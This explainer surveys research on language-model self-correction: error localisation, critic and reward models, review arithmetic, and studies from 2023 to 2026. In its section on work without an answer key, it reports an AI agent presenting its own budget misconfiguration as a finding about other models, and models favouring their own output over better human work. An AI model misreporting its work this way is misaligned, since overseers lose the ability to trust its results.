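# Self-correction and critique in language model reasoning

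## What self-correction involves

In self-correction, a language model revises its own output. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a problem in mathematics or logic, current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought. An early mistake in the chain can make the later steps wrong. Researchers want to know whether a model can find and fix such mistakes, either alone or with the help of a critic, a model that judges reasoning.

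A model asked how many positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20 might write the following chain of reasoning.

1. We need x² + 4x + 4 < 20.
2. The left side factors, so (x + 2)² < 16.
3. Therefore x + 2 < 4.
4. Only x = 1 works, so the answer is 1.

The correct answer is 2, because the expression is 9 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 2, both under 20, but 25 at x = 3. Step 2 factors the expression correctly but miscopies the bound as 16 instead of 20. The problem and the error come from *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), though in that paper's version the chain continues to a final answer of 5.

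Step 2 is the first error, the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what comes before it. Steps 3 and 4 also reach false conclusions, but each follows from the previous step, so checking those two steps alone would reveal no error. A prefix is the problem together with the steps up to a given point. The longest sound prefix here is the problem plus step 1.

### Why a model cannot erase

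Mainstream language models are autoregressive: they choose each token based on the tokens already written, and they cannot change those earlier tokens. They can still correct their reasoning in later tokens. After step 4, for example, a model can write that the bound in step 2 should have been 20 and work forward again from there. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that mistakes in such a model are permanent and spread through the rest of the output, which is true of the tokens but too strong a claim about the reasoning.

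In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted an error in a half-finished solution and had Llama 3.3 70B continue it. The problem was about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime, and they changed the 1.2 to 1.5. The solution reached an overtime rate of $15 before the model wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated the rate as $12.

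As a model generates text, it rereads its whole context (the problem and everything written so far), including the bad line if it is left in place. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* that wrong content in the context takes up room and contaminates later reasoning. When a model returns to the example, its own text still presents "(x + 2)² < 16" as an established fact.

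Outside software can remove it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes one step at a time. When the model later identifies a step as faulty, a program discards that step and everything after it, then has the model continue from what remains. In the example, cutting at step 2 leaves only the problem and step 1, neither of which contains the 16.

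A few designs let a model change what it has written. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds a backspace action that deletes the previous token. Diffusion language models, surveyed by Kuleshov and colleagues, start from a masked or random sequence and refine it over many passes, and some versions can overwrite a token they filled in earlier. Mainstream models can do neither, so they either correct errors later in the text or rely on a program to truncate it.

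### Four jobs

A successful correction requires four separate steps: noticing that something is wrong, locating the first error, producing a better continuation, and deciding which version to keep.

Noticing an error doesn't require knowing where it is. Substituting x = 2 into the original inequality gives 16 < 20, which refutes the claim that only x = 1 works but doesn't show which step was wrong.

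Locating the error means identifying step 2. If the model selects step 3 instead, the false inequality stays in the prefix and the next attempt will probably end at 1 again. Selecting step 1 does less harm, because the model rewrites a sound step unnecessarily but also discards the faulty one.

The better continuation starts from (x + 2)² < 20. That gives x + 2 < √20, or about 4.47, so x can be 1 or 2. Even given the exact location of the error, a model can fail at this step by repeating the error or making a new one.

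There are now two answers, 1 and 2, and somebody has to choose between them. The choice matters most when the first answer was right, since a model that revises freely will also change right answers to wrong ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, regard preventing such changes as the key to successful self-correction.

Researchers divide the work in slightly different ways. Samanta and colleagues divide it into verification, localization and correction, while Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, uses detection, localization and correction. Neither has a separate name for the final choice. The division is useful because a model can be good at one step and poor at the next, as Li's measurements show. On a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its own wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27%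 of them when asked to verify its work and fix any errors. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and repaired 29%. A model can repair an error it never flagged because a request to check the work often leads it to solve the problem again. These are old models, and the percentages rest on 168 and 148 wrong solutions, so they don't show how current systems perform.

### Three settings

In the oldest setting, the model finishes its answer, and a person or program then prompts it to look again and make a second attempt. Huang and colleagues prompted the model three times: to solve the problem, to review its solution and write feedback, and to answer the original question again given that feedback. They call self-correction "intrinsic" when the model gets no outside feedback on whether its output was right.

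The opposite of intrinsic self-correction is correction with an oracle, a source that supplies the right answer or the location of the error. In some experiments, the answer key stops the loop as soon as the model's answer is right. The model then cannot spoil a correct answer, because the key does the fourth job for it. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of the field, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class this use of an answer key as unrealistic. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the answers has little need for the model. Oracles are still useful in research because they can isolate one part of the process. For instance, if an oracle does the noticing, researchers can study locating by itself.

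In backtracking, the model abandons recent steps and continues from an earlier point in the same chain, without a new prompt. Such turns often begin with "wait" or "however", but these words alone are weak evidence of backtracking. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning towards explanations, graders count a backtrack only where the model explicitly recognises a flaw in its own earlier reasoning and changes direction because of it. If the model makes a wrong claim and never recognises the error, they record an unresolved contradiction. By that rule, the four-step chain above contains no backtrack, but it would contain one if a fifth step withdrew the 16.

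Revision can also draw on a separate critic. Xi and colleagues call the model that solves the problem the actor. The actor takes a problem x and generates a solution y. The critic takes both and generates a critique c, and the actor then generates a new solution y′ from x, y and c. Without c, this is the second attempt described above. In the example, the critique would be that step 2 is wrong and should read (x + 2)² < 20. The critic has detected and located the error, so the actor only has to continue from the corrected step.

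Whether this last arrangement counts as self-correction depends partly on the definition. Kamoi and colleagues use the term broadly, for any method that refines a model's responses with language models at the time of use, with or without outside tools. But they warn that if a different model supplies the feedback, the result cannot show whether the first model can improve its own answers.

### Critics that score

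A critic can express its judgement in words or as a number. A critic that gives numbers is called a reward model, and there are two kinds. An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, based on how likely its final answer is to be right. A process reward model scores every step. For the example, a good outcome reward model would return one low number. A good process reward model would return a high number for step 1 and a low one for step 2, which would also locate the error.

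Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained both kinds of reward model at OpenAI. For the process reward model, people labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained on these labels only as far as the first incorrect step. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores, so one low-scoring step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with steps scored 0.95 and 0.1 scores at most 0.095.

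The dataset behind that model holds about 800,000 human labels, and labels of this sort are expensive. The cheaper route runs through rollouts. A rollout is a completion that a model writes from a given prefix through to a final answer. The value of a prefix is the probability that a given model reaches the right answer from there, and the share of successful rollouts estimates it:

value(problem, steps 1 to k) ≈ successful rollouts ÷ all rollouts

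Suppose nine in ten rollouts reach the answer 2 when they continue from the end of step 1, but only one in ten do when they continue from the end of step 2. The estimated value falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which suggests that step 2 contains an error. A search-trained critic learns from labels of this kind, which come from rollouts or tree search rather than from people marking the steps. Tree search branches into several continuations at each step and compares their outcomes.

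This substitution changes what a step's score means. The human labels of Lightman and colleagues record whether a step is correct and reasonable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer, which is the value of the prefix. The two measures often agree but can differ. A strong model might spot the miscopied bound and still reach 2 in most rollouts, so the value stays high despite the error. The value can also be low after a correct step if the model is weak enough to fail from almost anywhere. The case for search-trained critics therefore depends heavily on how often drops in value coincide with incorrect steps.

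### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main ways developers teach models to solve, criticise or revise. The model learns to imitate example outputs. To train a critic, for example, developers collect wrong chains of reasoning paired with good written critiques, and training makes the tokens of those critiques more probable when the model sees such a chain. Xi and colleagues trained their critic this way.

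In reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less so. The method in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an account of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the arithmetic. The model writes 16 solutions to a question, and a fixed rule checks each final answer. Each solution's reward r then becomes an advantage A, relative to the rest of its group:

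A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions to the example reach the correct answer, 2, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The four correct solutions get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain that writes 16, retracts it and ends at 2 earns the same credit as one that reaches 2 without a mistake.

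### From second looks to reasoning models

In 2023, researchers mostly studied self-correction by prompting chat models to review their finished answers. Huang and colleagues found that the models' accuracy on reasoning problems tended to fall after such review unless an oracle indicated whether an answer was correct. A year later, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone made self-correction work for general tasks, although self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

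With reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, self-correction moved into that chain. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 in September 2024, credited reinforcement learning with teaching the model to recognise and correct its mistakes as it reasoned. DeepSeek reported similar behaviour a few months later, including a sudden rise in its model's use of the word "wait" during training.

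In late 2026, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues published *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, which describes backtracking as a defining characteristic of these models' chains of thought. They also counted the answers that three open reasoning models proposed in each chain. In 84 to 89% of chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, so revisiting its work usually did not change the answer. It stated that answer five to nine times on average before stopping.

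## Testing whether a second look improves answers

In the standard test, a model answers a set of questions. Before grading the answers, researchers ask the model to review each one and answer again. They word this request the same way every time so that it doesn't hint at which answers were wrong. They then grade both rounds against the answer key and sort the questions into four groups: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times.

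### The arithmetic of a review

The first-round accuracy a is the share of first answers that are right. The breakage rate b is the share of those right answers that become wrong in the review, and the repair rate f is the share of wrong first answers that become right. Together, a, b and f determine the share of answers in each group.

| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
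| First answer right | a(1 − b) | ab |
| First answer wrong | (1 − a)f | (1 − a)(1 − f) |

Adding up the column of right second answers gives the accuracy after the review:

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

A model that answers 1,000 questions with accuracy a = 0.80 starts with 800 right answers. If a second look makes a fraction b = 0.05 of these wrong, 760 remain right. If the model also corrects a fraction f = 0.10 of its 200 wrong answers, it gains 20 and accuracy falls to 0.78. If f = 0.30, it gains 60 and accuracy rises to 0.82.

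The review helps only when repairs outnumber breakages, so (1 − a)f must exceed ab, or equivalently f/b > a/(1 − a). At an accuracy a of 0.80, the repair rate f must be more than four times the breakage rate b, and at 0.90 more than nine times. With b still at 0.05, a model that starts at 0.90 would need to repair over 45% of its errors to gain from the review. If it breaks more than one in nine of its right answers, even repairing every error can't make up the loss. A model whose accuracy rises while its repair and breakage rates stay the same can therefore go from gaining by the review to losing by it.

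For the same reason, a repair rate alone doesn't show whether reviewing improves answers overall. Li's 27% repair rate for GPT-3.5 covers only solutions that were already wrong, so we don't know how many correct solutions the same request would have made wrong.

Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, follow this pattern. Across five models without built-in long reasoning, self-correction spoiled 342 correct answers and repaired 233 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points in accuracy. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to spoil. In about 70% of the spoiled cases, the model had reported a problem in a correct solution. When an answer stayed wrong, it was usually because the model repeated it.

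### Repeated rounds

Researchers can feed the second answer back for a third attempt, and so on. If b and f stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles where repairs and breakages cancel out. Setting the new accuracy equal to the old one gives that level:

limit = f / (f + b)

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. With b = 0.05 and f = 0.10, the limit is 0.67, and a model that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.78, 0.76 and 0.75 in the first three rounds. With f = 0.30, the limit is 0.86, and the same model rises to 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − b − f, so a model that changes its answers more often approaches the limit faster.

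Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same result using different terms. Their "confidence level" is 1 − b and their "critique score" is f. They call the limit an upper bound, which is right when accuracy rises towards it, but accuracy that starts above the limit will fall to it.

To test the theory, they estimated both rates from a single round of self-correction and used them to predict the later rounds. They then ran five rounds with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight datasets. The predicted and measured accuracy curves were close. Artificially changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. When an oracle protects right answers, b is zero and the predicted limit is 100%, and the measured accuracy converged to that limit.

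The theory assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, which Yang and colleagues arranged in their experiments, and that the average rates hold steady, which they found to be roughly true. There is reason to expect some drift in these rates, because some wrong answers may be easier to repair than others. Suppose half of a model's 100 wrong answers have a 40% chance of repair and the other half have none. The first round repairs 20, a rate of 20%. The 80 that remain include only 30 repairable ones, so the next round repairs 12, or 15%. A prediction based on the first round would then overestimate later repairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real self-correction can be much more complex than their theory, and they leave further tests on multi-step reasoning to later work. The eight models they tested are also old by now.

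### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the best-known version of this test. They chose three datasets on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. HotpotQA's questions require the model to combine several facts, and they used the same 100 as an earlier paper. GPT-3.5 answered every question. To save money, they sampled 200 questions from each of the two larger datasets for the other models.

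Each model had up to two rounds of review. In a separate run, the answer key was used to decide when to stop the review. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Model and dataset | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
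| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, every model lost accuracy on both of the larger datasets. Llama 2 70B had an especially large drop on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed because it usually kept its answer, but when it did change one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions, so each percentage point represents only two answers.

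The collapse of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA is the oddest result in the table. For accuracy to fall that far, the model must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers in the first review. The partial recovery in the second round is also odd, because the curves that Yang and colleagues describe approach their limit from one side. If the rates were the same in both rounds, the three figures imply that a right answer survived review about 36% of the time and a wrong one became right about 46% of the time, so the model was more likely to end up right if it had started out wrong. A review prompt that led the model to abandon whichever answer it had chosen would have that effect. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the false options often look somewhat relevant and a request for review can bias the model towards another one.

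They also ask, more generally, why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer to begin with. They argue that a well-trained model with a well-designed prompt should already give close to its best response. Asking for a review adds text to the prompt but no information about the problem, so it can pull the model away from that response.

### Three faults in earlier claims

Several papers from 2023 had reported that self-correction worked. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed at a task writes a reflection on the failure and tries again with that text in its context. Huang and colleagues reran methods of this kind and traced the gains to three faults in how researchers had measured them.

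Reflexion's gains on reasoning questions depended on an oracle of this kind, which sets b to zero, so accuracy can only stay level or rise. On the HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion paper, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% with the answer key and fell from 49% to 43% without it.

An oracle reveals even more on multiple-choice tests, because every "try again" eliminates an option. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, a program that guessed at random among the remaining options would correct half of all errors within two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 itself reached 89.7%, so rethinking may have contributed very little to the gain. The rise on GSM8K is more informative, since its answers are numbers that a model can't easily guess. GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its wrong answers there, though a fresh attempt would probably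 have solved some of those problems too.

Some comparisons also used unequal amounts of computation. A review takes extra calls to the model, which could instead have produced more first attempts. Such calls are usually used for self-consistency, in which the model solves the problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues used this method to check a claim by Du and colleagues (2023) that copies of a model improve when they debate one another. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered the GSM8K questions, then read and revised each other's answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all. Debate reached 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer and 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses. Du and colleagues had compared debate with a vote over only three responses, which scores 82.5% and makes debate look slightly better.

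Self-Refine's flaw was a weak first prompt. One of its tests, CommonGen-Hard, asks a model to write text that includes every concept on a list. The feedback prompt explained this task more fully than the first prompt had, so the second attempt benefited from better instructions. Self-Refine reported that scores rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues reran the same prompts, the score rose less, from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

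### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) object to the wording of the review prompts and the temperature setting used in the 2023 experiments.

One example of biased wording involves a CommonSenseQA question about where you can find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". When asked only to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field". The first prompt implies that the answer has problems, which breaks the rule that a review request should give no hint about whether the answer is correct.

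Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Suppose a model at temperature 1 rejects a right answer 30% of the time. At 0.5, by the formula in the paper, it will reject that answer about 16% of the time, and at zero it never will. But a model that leans towards the wrong verdict will give that verdict every time at zero, so lowering the temperature only helps when the model already leans towards the right one.

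Liu and colleagues also address why a model wouldn't get the problem right at once. They say that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer despite having the right knowledge, and that a review gives it more reasoning to base its final answer on, much as a chain of thought does. On this view, the model should give its reasons before its verdict, since a verdict that comes first can't benefit from them.

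They tested this with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA at zero temperature. When the first answer included reasoning, accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.49% if the review gave its reasons before its verdict, and to 76.00% if the verdict came first. When the first answer came without reasoning, a reasons-first review raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%, and a verdict-first review lowered it to 74.77%. If the set is the same 1,221 questions that Huang and colleagues used, as the percentages suggest, the three gains are seven, one and seven questions. Answering without reasoning and then doing a reasons-first review gave the same accuracy as including reasoning in the first answer and skipping the review.

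In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 already ran at zero temperature, and both still lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tried three review prompts, one of which read "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With that neutral wording, GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model, avoided nearly all of the loss, dropping only half a point on each dataset after two rounds, or one question in 200. Llama 2 still lost about 20 points on each.

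A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view. It found that many papers had overstated how well self-correction works by using impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. It found no successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, where an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

### Repeats with newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues study that exception in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). They picked tasks on which they expected a second look to help, ran them at zero temperature, and published all four transitions for three benchmarks. One was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. The values are hard to find but easy to check by going through the formula clause by clause. The others were BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks,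 and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

The published figures are shares of the whole test set. Dividing them by the share of right or wrong first answers gives b and f. All figures here are percentages.

| Model and task | First accuracy | Breakage rate b | Repair rate f | Second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 6 | 50 | 65.0 |
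| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open-ended | 80.9 | 0.5 | 9 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple-choice | 84.0 | 3 | 25 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice | 35.0 | 38 | 20 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2 | 27 | 16 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5 | 63 | 17 | 20.0 |

The SAT results are the clearest success. The review eliminated about two thirds of the errors on average across five models, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. No model changed its answer from right to wrong on more than 2.1% of all the problems. The models made these large gains without outside feedback, on a task where they can check their answers mechanically.

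Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, also gained on BBEH. It kept nearly all of its right answers, which is necessary for a review to help a model that starts above 80%. But it also corrected few of its errors on the open-ended questions, and the total gain was 1.4 points. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model has less room to improve or has already corrected itself while reasoning. The gain of about one point on the multiple-choice questions was not statistically significant, and neither was Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain on HLE.

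DeepSeek V3.1's result on HLE looks better than those, with a statistically significant rise of 6.5 points, but the model abandoned 63% of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with, and because switching from a wrong option on a multiple-choice question sometimes lands on the right one by chance. At those rates, its accuracy would level off at about 22% no matter how many times it reviewed its answers. A gain from a low starting point is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

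To see which tasks benefited, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate each BBEH sub-task by how checkable its answers were and how much reasoning it needed. Accuracy gains correlated with both ratings, more strongly with checkability (0.65) than with reasoning (0.54). Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, gained little or lost accuracy. In one of the word games they also ran, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score.

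The study avoids an oracle, but it still compares methods that use unequal amounts of compute. On BBEH and HLE, the model produced an answer, a critique and a revision, and the baseline was a single answer. Stav and colleagues leave majority voting and other uses of the extra calls to future work. Their results show that a second look can improve on a single answer, especially where checking is easy, but not that it beats voting over three attempts.

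### Work without an answer key

Counting transitions requires questions with known answers, and people now give models plenty of work that has none. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Relying on first attempts keeps breakages low but leaves errors unrepaired. Preferring their own output to better work is a failure at the last of the four jobs, deciding which version to keep.

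*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra made an error that a second look could have caught. It set the token budget too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own output and sometimes increased it.

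Models can also find faults in their work and still fail to fix them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that worked on research projects and used AI tools to review their own results. These reviews included many of the objections that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in unpromising directions. They had dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

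## Finding out why correction fails

A low repair rate doesn't show which of the four jobs went wrong, so researchers have an oracle do some of them. If a model succeeds when told where the error is but fails otherwise, it is weak at locating errors.

### Locating the first error

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can find mistakes, separately from whether they can correct them. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle. The puzzles are artificial, but the mistakes in the chains are hard to dispute. In one chain, the model has to put four words in alphabetical order. Its first three steps are sound, but the fourth leaves out "hypochlorite".

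For four of the puzzles, at least three people read each chain and stopped at the first wrong step. They had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 means full agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement). For the fifth puzzle, which involves closing nested brackets, a program did most of the labelling.

A model then had to name the exact step containing the first error, or report that there was none. Tyen and colleagues tried asking once about the whole chain, asking about each step, and asking the model to reason about each step before judging it. GPT-4 had the best overall accuracy, at 52.87%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo never got above 15%. Asking more questions gave the model more chances to raise a false alarm. On word-sorting chains with no errors, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time when asked about the whole chain, but only 59% when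 it reasoned about every step.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. They also tested two versions of Qwen3 30B, only one of which has training in long reasoning. The table gives the percentage of chains that each model judged correctly.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 | Qwen3 30B, ordinary | Qwen3 30B, reasoning | o3 |
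|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The GPT-4 column understates what GPT-4 could do, because its scores come from the question about the whole chain. When it reasoned about each step, it had already reached 91% on shuffled objects. Even so, the 2023 conclusion that models cannot find reasoning errors no longer holds for most of these puzzles. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one on word sorting and brackets, but hardly any better on arithmetic and shuffled objects. Since PaLM 2 wrote all the chains, these scores measure how well a model finds another model's errors, which may differ from how well it finds its own.

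### Cutting at the error and trying again

To test repair without locating, Tyen and colleagues gave a model the true location and used the following procedure.

1. Cut the chain just before the first error.
2. Have the model write eight versions of the next step at temperature 1.
3. Discard any version that repeats the faulty step, and keep the most probable of the rest.
4. Have the model continue from there at temperature zero until it reaches a new answer.

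They also ran the procedure from randomly chosen locations to see how much of the gain came just from trying again. The table gives the repair and breakage rates in percent.

| Puzzle | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
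| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |

Restarting from the true location of the mistake repaired more answers than restarting from a random one on every puzzle, but random locations still repaired about half as many on four of the five. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, so the paper's title somewhat overstates how well models correct mistakes. Some right answers became wrong because the procedure also cuts chains that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer.

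As with any review, whether the procedure helps overall depends on the starting accuracy. At the rates for shuffled objects, it raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 87%. That threshold is rough because the breakage rate comes from only 45 right answers, three of which became wrong.

In practice, something other than an oracle has to locate the mistake. Tyen and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave the true location a set percentage of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most puzzles, the repair rate exceeded the breakage rate when the classifier was right 60 to 70% of the time. That is accurate enough to help a model that starts with half its answers right, but a model that starts with 90% right would need a much more accurate classifier.

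They also trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the five puzzles and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each puzzle. It beat a much larger PaLM 2 that had not been trained for this task by 4 to 23 percentage points on four of the five puzzles. A critic may therefore not need to be as large as the model it checks.

### One thought at a time

Samanta and colleagues tested whether models could locate their own errors if they wrote their reasoning in separate steps. In their system, Thought-ICS (for "iterative correction sampling"), each step is one observation, calculation or deduction. Once the model has reached an answer, the system shows it the numbered steps and asks it to identify the first wrong one. For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary chains of thought and had to quote the passage that contained the error. A program then searched for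 the quotation and cut the chain there.

They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three stronger models served as the oracle for location, and when they disagreed, the earliest step any of them chose counted as the true one. All three chose the same step in only 51% of cases, although they were within one step of each other in 74%. Their labels are therefore much less certain than the human labels in BIG-Bench Mistake.

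A location counted as successful if the steps before it contained no error (a clean prefix). Models achieved this about 60 to 80% of the time when they wrote one thought at a time, and 30 to 45% with ordinary chains. Larger models did better, and their choices clustered around the oracle's step. Smaller models more often chose a later step, which left the original error in place. A model that always chose step 1 would score 100% on this measure, but the clustering shows that the larger models weren't doing that.

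Some of the difference may come from how the models had to point to an error. A small mistake in a quotation can make the text search fail, and only about a third of the cases with ordinary chains gave a usable position for both the model and the oracle. Samanta and colleagues did not test ordinary chains with numbers added afterwards, because they considered splitting such chains into steps unreliable. It is unclear whether writing one thought at a time makes errors easier to find or just easier to point to.

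A retry from a clean prefix was two to four times as likely to succeed as one from a prefix that still contained the error. But the overall difference in success rate was only about five percentage points, so most single retries failed either way, and the system relies on repeated rounds.

When wrong answers were flagged to the models using an answer key, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points over ordinary chains. The table shows where the gain came from on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and the hardest level of MATH, with the percentage of correct answers averaged across the eight models.

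| Method | AIME | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary chain, corrected with the answer key | 25.6 | 39.8 |
| One thought at a time | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| One thought at a time, corrected with the answer key | 44.4 | 57.5 |
| One thought at a time, corrected without the answer key | 32.9 | 39.6 |

On AIME, more than half of the total gain came from the change in how the models wrote, before any correction. Extra length may explain part of this, since an ordinary chain could use at most 2,048 tokens, while one written the new way could run to 100 thoughts of 150 tokens or more. On MATH, most of the gain came from correction with the answer key.

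The last row is the autonomous version, in which the model judges its own answers. A single check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. The system then broke 10.9% of the initially right answers and fixed only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues also tried nine checks per answer, revising only if all nine rejected it. Both rates fell, but the system still broke a larger share of right answers (6.0%) than it fixed of wrong ones (3.5%).

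They then added a rule that restores the first answer when the system runs out of rounds or when the model calls its answer wrong but can't find a faulty step. With this rule, Thought-ICS beat two other self-correction methods on seven of the eight models. But those comparisons include the benefit of writing one thought at a time, which added about 6.5 points on average across the study's six benchmarks. Autonomous correction added only about one more. The answer key made such a difference because the models were poor at noticing when their answers were wrong.

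### The same error in two places

A model may also recognise an error in someone else's work but leave the same error alone in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own turn. In one example, the error was answering 1 + 1 with 3. The model objected and gave the right answer when the 3 was in the user's message, but stopped writing without correcting it when the 3 was in its own turn.

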